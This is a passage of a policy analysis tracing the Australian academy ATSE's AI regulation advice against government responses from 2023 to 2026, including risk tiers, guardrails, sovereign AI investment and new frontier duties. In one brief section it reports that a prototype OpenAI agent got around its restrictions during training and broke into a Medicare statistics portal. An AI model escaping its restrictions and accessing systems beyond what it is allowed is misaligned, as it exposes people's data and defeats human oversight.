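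It is harder to show that the models must also be Australian. A hospital could train a foreign model further on Australian records and test it on Australian patients. If the tests went well, it's not obvious that an entirely Australian model would be more accurate. It might give the hospital more control, since the hospital would not depend on a foreign company to keep the service running or leave it unchanged. That is a reason to want Australian models for some critical services, but not for every AI system in the country.

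Developing a system in Australia does not make it responsible either. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used Australian data on welfare recipients, and Davis and colleagues attribute many of its problems to how officials and technical systems interacted. ATSE's warning about datasets that reflect existing disadvantage applies equally to Australian and foreign datasets.

### The 2025 investment plans

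By 2025 ATSE had developed the investment argument into a full programme. In *Made in Australia* it asked for A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years, centred on five to seven government-owned "AI factories". Researchers, small businesses and government agencies could use powerful computers and shared data at these hubs to develop AI. The aim was sovereign AI, which ATSE defined as capability that Australians develop, publicly own, operate and control.

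In 2023 ATSE's remedy for offshore data was to make foreign systems follow Australian rules. It later warned that foreign companies might store, analyse or sell Australian data in ways that break those rules, and it wanted Australia to have its own systems. It also stressed that putting foreign-owned data centres in Australia would not be enough. This fits the lesson of Clearview better than Recommendation 6 did, because ATSE now treated control of the company as more important than the location of the server.

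The programme also creates a privacy problem. ATSE's list of nationally significant datasets includes Medicare records and My Health Record, the national system of personal health summaries. ATSE had wanted to protect this kind of data in 2023. It proposed strong privacy and security practices for the shared datasets, and access to the health records is already restricted. Even so, building models on Australian data means giving more developers access to sensitive information, which can leak even under public ownership.

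In November 2025, ATSE and the consulting firm Kearney followed with an economic case, *Unleashing growth*. They estimated that Australian governments had invested just over A$300 million in AI in five years, while ten other economies, including the European Union, had announced an average of almost A$14 billion each, adjusted for the size of Australia's economy. Saudi Arabia accounts for about half of the combined total, and without it the average falls to about A$7.4 billion. The figures also include plans that governments had announced but not yet carried out. Australia is still far behind on this measure, since even Canada, the lowest of the ten, comes to A$1.7 billion.

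The economic forecasts give less support to the idea that Australia needs its own models. ATSE projected that AI would add A$135–190 billion to annual output by 2034 at current levels of government investment, and that the extra A$5 billion would raise this by A$25–45 billion. About three-quarters of the total gain would come from existing businesses adopting AI, which they can often do with foreign products. The forecast for the extra investment also depends on public money attracting A$27–49 billion in private capital, an assumption based partly on much larger American and European projects.

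By then ATSE had narrowed its claim about Australian models. It proposed specialised ones for fields such as geoscience, health and banking, and described Australian models as a "potential niche focus". It acknowledged that the country had little experience training the most advanced systems. It cited Switzerland, which had trained an open model on infrastructure costing about A$70 million a year, as evidence that a national model need not cost billions. It also broadened its definition of sovereign AI to include private companies. These positions are easier to defend than the one in the 2023 submission, though private ownership weakens the promise of public control.

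Regulation remained part of the programme, as one of six priorities. ATSE urged the government to speed up its reviews and settle "the nature and extent of enforceable obligations", but again did not say what those obligations should be. The Australian Academy of Science was more specific in its 2024 response to the government's proposals for mandatory guardrails, recommending a new AI Act covering the whole economy and an investment strategy for computing, training and research. The two academies agreed more about investment than about regulation. When the government announced an Office of AI in July 2026, both welcomed it but said that coordination or governance would not be enough without investment, ATSE in *New AI Office only the first step* (2026) and the Academy of Science in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*.

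## What the government adopted, and what happened later

The federal government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, almost six months after ATSE's submission. The response created no legal duties, but the government promised to consult further on mandatory guardrails, its term for duties on developers and deployers such as testing, transparency and accountability. It had not clearly decided to introduce any. In one passage it described its next task as working out what mandatory safeguards are appropriate, and in another as working out whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate at all.

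### Findings, principles and actions

Besides receiving written submissions, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. Almost all the submissions called for government action on the harms of AI, and submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. The Australian Government concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, especially from high-risk uses and frontier models. It also concluded that many uses, such as monitoring biodiversity or automating a firm's internal processes, needed no regulatory response.

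Five principles were to guide the government's next steps. It would base duties on risk, keep them proportionate, develop them openly, work with other countries and put communities first. These principles are so broad that they rule out very little. The international principle referred to the Bletchley Declaration, an AI safety statement that Australia had signed in November 2023 with the European Union and 27 other countries.

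The immediate actions were all voluntary or advisory. The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, would write a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. The department would discuss voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. Reforms to privacy, online safety and misinformation law would continue separately.

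The government also listed duties it might later make compulsory in high-risk settings. Developers might have to test systems before and after release, report publicly on what the systems can do and what data they were trained on, and give named people responsibility for safety. The minister, Husic, added "possible forms of certification" in his announcement of the response, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*.

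### How the response compares with ATSE's recommendations

The table lists ATSE's six recommendations with the closest wording in the government's response. "Matched" means only that the government said it would consider something similar.

| ATSE's recommendation | Verdict | Closest wording in the response | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules "consistent with the OECD AI principles" and able to adapt | Partly matched | "consistent with the Bletchley Declaration"; "interoperable with global processes" | A different international benchmark, and no method for updating the rules |
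| 2. Graded duties for "AI systems under development" | Matched | Duties based on risk from "the use, deployment or development of AI" | Mandatory duties only in high-risk settings; no ban on dangerous tests |
| 3. Risk categories checked against "real-world outcomes" by experts and affected people | Partly matched | Testing "before and after release", including by "independent experts" | Experts would test the system, not reconsider its category; affected people have no set role |
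| 4. "Reporting of aggregate data for medium risk AI systems" | Absent | "public reporting on AI system limitations, capabilities" and suitable uses | No medium tier, and no reporting of results across the people affected |
| 5. Risk categories that include "the risk posed by data inputs" | Partly matched | "public reporting on data a model is trained on" | Developers would disclose data, but its sensitivity would not affect the risk rating |
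| 6. Australian privacy and security rules "regardless of the location of their servers" | Absent | "implementing the privacy law reforms" | Nothing on where servers are, though existing law already covered much of this |

Even where the government's position matches ATSE's, the match is weak evidence that ATSE influenced it. Many submitters wanted rules to apply before release, and the government could have taken the idea from any of them. In its interim response, the government credits the research centre ADM+S when describing harms at each stage of development, and quotes UNICEF and an insurance technology group, but the main text does not name ATSE. ATSE may have had more influence through the earlier Rapid Response report. The government also cited that report, according to *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024).

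The government's plan differed most from ATSE's submission in its risk tiers. ATSE had accepted three tiers and tried to improve them. The government now planned duties for high-risk settings and wanted low-risk use to continue "largely unimpeded", but did not mention a level in between. The scheme therefore had no place for aggregate reporting, which ATSE had attached to the medium tier.

What would have happened to medium-risk systems is less clear. The discussion paper described medium-risk harms as "difficult to reverse". The interim response treated harms that are "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a reason to consider a setting high risk, so part of the old medium tier may have moved up. The government also noted that the European Union's list of high-risk uses included recruitment. If Australia had done the same, hiring software could have faced outside testing and continuing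 audits, which is more scrutiny than ATSE had asked for. But the government had not yet defined "high risk". If its definition had excluded hiring software, an employer might have had no new duties, not even the self-assessment in the original draft.

Misclassifying a system matters more under the government's scheme because it has only two risk levels. If the advertising system in ATSE's gambling example had first been classified as low risk, nobody would have had to check it. A later review of its outcomes, as in Recommendation 3, would have been more useful under this scheme than under the one ATSE was commenting on. The government included the tendency of self-assessment to underestimate risk in its list of objections to risk-based regulation, but left the solution to further work.

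### The A$75.7 million for AI

On ATSE's request for investment in research and skills, the government replied with money it had already budgeted. The response lists A$75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 Budget:

- A$34.5 million to continue two graduate programs that train AI and technology specialists
- A$21.6 million to expand the National AI Centre
- A$17 million for centres that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI

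These come to A$73.1 million. The remaining A$2.6 million appears to be that year's share of older funding for the National AI Centre, which the response mentions in the same passage.

The graduate programs fit ATSE's request for skills. The centres for small businesses serve a different purpose, since a business can adopt AI without anyone in Australia doing research on it. The government described the National AI Centre as "doing important research", but it didn't say how much of the A$21.6 million would pay for that research, and it set aside nothing specifically for fundamental research. It promised to consider whether Australia needed an AI investment plan. The matter was still undecided, and ATSE spent much of the next two years pressing its argument.

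### ATSE's account of its own advice

ATSE welcomed the government's response the day it came out. In *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024), it said that the government had taken up "expert testing of AI systems and public reporting on AI system usage", and that its submission had recommended both. This gives the submission too much credit.

Under Recommendation 3, experts would review a system's risk category. Testing could supply some of their evidence, but it is a separate task, since a panel can reclassify a system based on its results without testing it, and outside testers can find faults without having a say in the category. The submission discusses testing during development, but ATSE did not recommend that outside experts do this testing.

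The claim about public reporting has a similar problem. ATSE never said that its aggregate reports should be public. Even if it meant them to be, the government was proposing different reports, on an AI system's capabilities and proper uses. A developer could describe these in full for a hiring tool without revealing that employers using it shortlist 10% of one group and 6% of another.

Katherine Woodthorpe, then ATSE's president, also asked the government to consult consumer advocates when it set risk thresholds. This request is closer to the submission, but Recommendation 3 would involve affected people later, to check how particular systems had turned out.

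In the same statement, ATSE said that it had urged stronger laws on misinformation. It gave that advice in its *Submission to the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2023* (2023), not in its AI submission, which does not mention misinformation. It sent the later submission to the communications department on 6 August, eleven days after the date on the AI submission. The draft bill would have given the media regulator powers over online platforms. ATSE wanted to extend those powers to print and broadcast news, which it held responsible for much of the spread of false claims, and to the design of private messaging services. It gave WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages as an example of good design, since the limit slows misinformation without anyone reading users' messages. It also wanted clear limits on the regulator's powers, so that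 politicians and officials could not decide what was true.

ATSE had worked on the subject before, in a joint submission with the Australian Academy of Science that responded to a review of the technology industry's voluntary code (ATSE and AAS, 2022).

### Ten guardrails, proposed and dropped

The department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, published on 5 September 2024, proposed ten duties for developers and deployers. They covered accountability, risk management, data governance, testing and monitoring, human oversight, notices to users, ways for affected people to challenge outcomes, information for other companies in the supply chain, record-keeping, and assessments to show compliance. The department published the voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time so that businesses could start preparing.

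The department's proposal was closer to ATSE's submission than the interim response had been. The guardrails included a clear process for contesting decisions, as ATSE had wanted. They also required organisations to manage the quality and origin of their data, although the sensitivity of the data still did not determine the risk level. The department proposed to judge a system by its foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones, which partly meets ATSE's objection that developers' intentions are a poor guide to harm. However, ATSE had also wanted someone to check such forecasts against what happened. The department treated general-purpose models separately, an issue ATSE's submission had not addressed.

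The department offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Parliament could add them to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law with common terms and amend other laws to match, or pass an AI Act for the whole economy. The consultation lasted a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to a law firm's note, *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

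ATSE supported the guardrails, the voluntary standard and the proposed principles for deciding what counts as high risk. ATSE's *Proposed AI guardrails a welcome step in curbing potential for harm* (2024) called the proposals an "important first step" and asked for a clear and accountable way to identify high-risk systems, so that none would "slip through the gaps". Unlike the Academy of Science, ATSE did not choose among the three legal options.

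Parliament never voted on the guardrails. On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which kept existing laws as the basis for dealing with AI. The news service of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the plan replaced the guardrails proposal and was partly a response to feedback on it. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended that year using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Other governments were also backing away from AI regulation. The European Union was considering a delay to its rules for high-risk AI, and the Trump administration was looking for ways to stop American states from regulating AI.

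The main new safety measure was an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave it the job of studying "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train models, and sharing information about "downstream" harms to the people on whom organisations use AI. Existing regulators, not the institute, would enforce the law.

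This arrangement is defensible because existing regulators know their industries, and discrimination or misleading conduct is unlawful whether or not a company uses AI. But in January 2024 the government had found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened. The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government had not systematically dealt with the weaknesses it identified. Complex systems make it hard to say who is responsible for a harm, and Australian courts had decided almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence and discrimination. They also noted that the government had scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts. A rejected job applicant could rely on discrimination law in principle, but would have few precedents and probably no figures to support a claim.

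ATSE's *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025) criticised the plan for committing too little money to Australian skills, infrastructure and AI companies. It welcomed the Safety Institute, wider access to government datasets and the government's expectations on data centres' use of energy and water. It didn't mention the guardrails that had been dropped. Fifteen months earlier, ATSE had called them an important first step, and in January 2024 Woodthorpe had said they were urgent.

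ATSE's silence about mandatory rules suggests that investment had become its higher priority, since the plan was the clearest occasion to defend those rules and ATSE used it to ask for funding. But ATSE hadn't necessarily changed its mind. In its reports that year, it still asked the government to settle companies' enforceable obligations, and a media release has room for only a few points.

### New rules after the Medicare breach

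The government returned to mandatory duties within a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The government commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The breach was only one reason for the change. Albanese had already spoken in favour of a more interventionist approach in July, before the government knew of the breach (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026).

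Under the proposal, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce the major risks of their models
- report incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The regulator could impose heavy penalties for breaches of the new duties, which apply to "frontier AI companies". The government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The duties depend on who built the model, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have depended largely on what an organisation used AI for. The new duties would therefore not cover an employer that screens applicants with AI, or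 the maker of its hiring software unless that company also developed frontier models.

The breach supports ATSE's case for regulating systems before release. The agent was a prototype that got around its restrictions during training, so rules that began at release would not have covered it. ATSE had wanted to ban tests that could foreseeably have large effects on government services. That ban might have prevented the breach, depending on what OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen, but a duty to secure systems during development would have applied either way.

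The proposal also comes close to the aim of Recommendation 6. The duties would bind every frontier company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), so a company could not avoid them by keeping its servers elsewhere. The proposal also includes a regulator and penalties, which ATSE's version did not.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which would mean attracting the computing used to train models. This resembles ATSE's 2023 argument that regulating foreign AI requires local research, but Arabia's version gives more weight to bargaining power. A company that trains its models in Australia has more to lose by defying an Australian regulator than one that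 only sells access there.

The duties are not yet law. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill, while Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027.

A change to privacy law matters more for the people in ATSE's hiring example. Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024, and from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. It therefore covers some cases in which a person makes the final decision. The 2023 discussion paper had left open whether such cases would be covered. The organisation must list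 the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the program uses.

On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a separate bill that would go further for government decisions. It would require federal agencies to assess the risks of significant automated decisions and explain those decisions to the people affected, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would not apply to private employers.

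The new privacy duty probably covers an employer that uses software to reject job applicants. An applicant could learn from the employer's privacy policy that a program helps screen applications and what kinds of information it uses. The employer would still not have to explain an individual rejection or publish how often the software shortlists people from each group.
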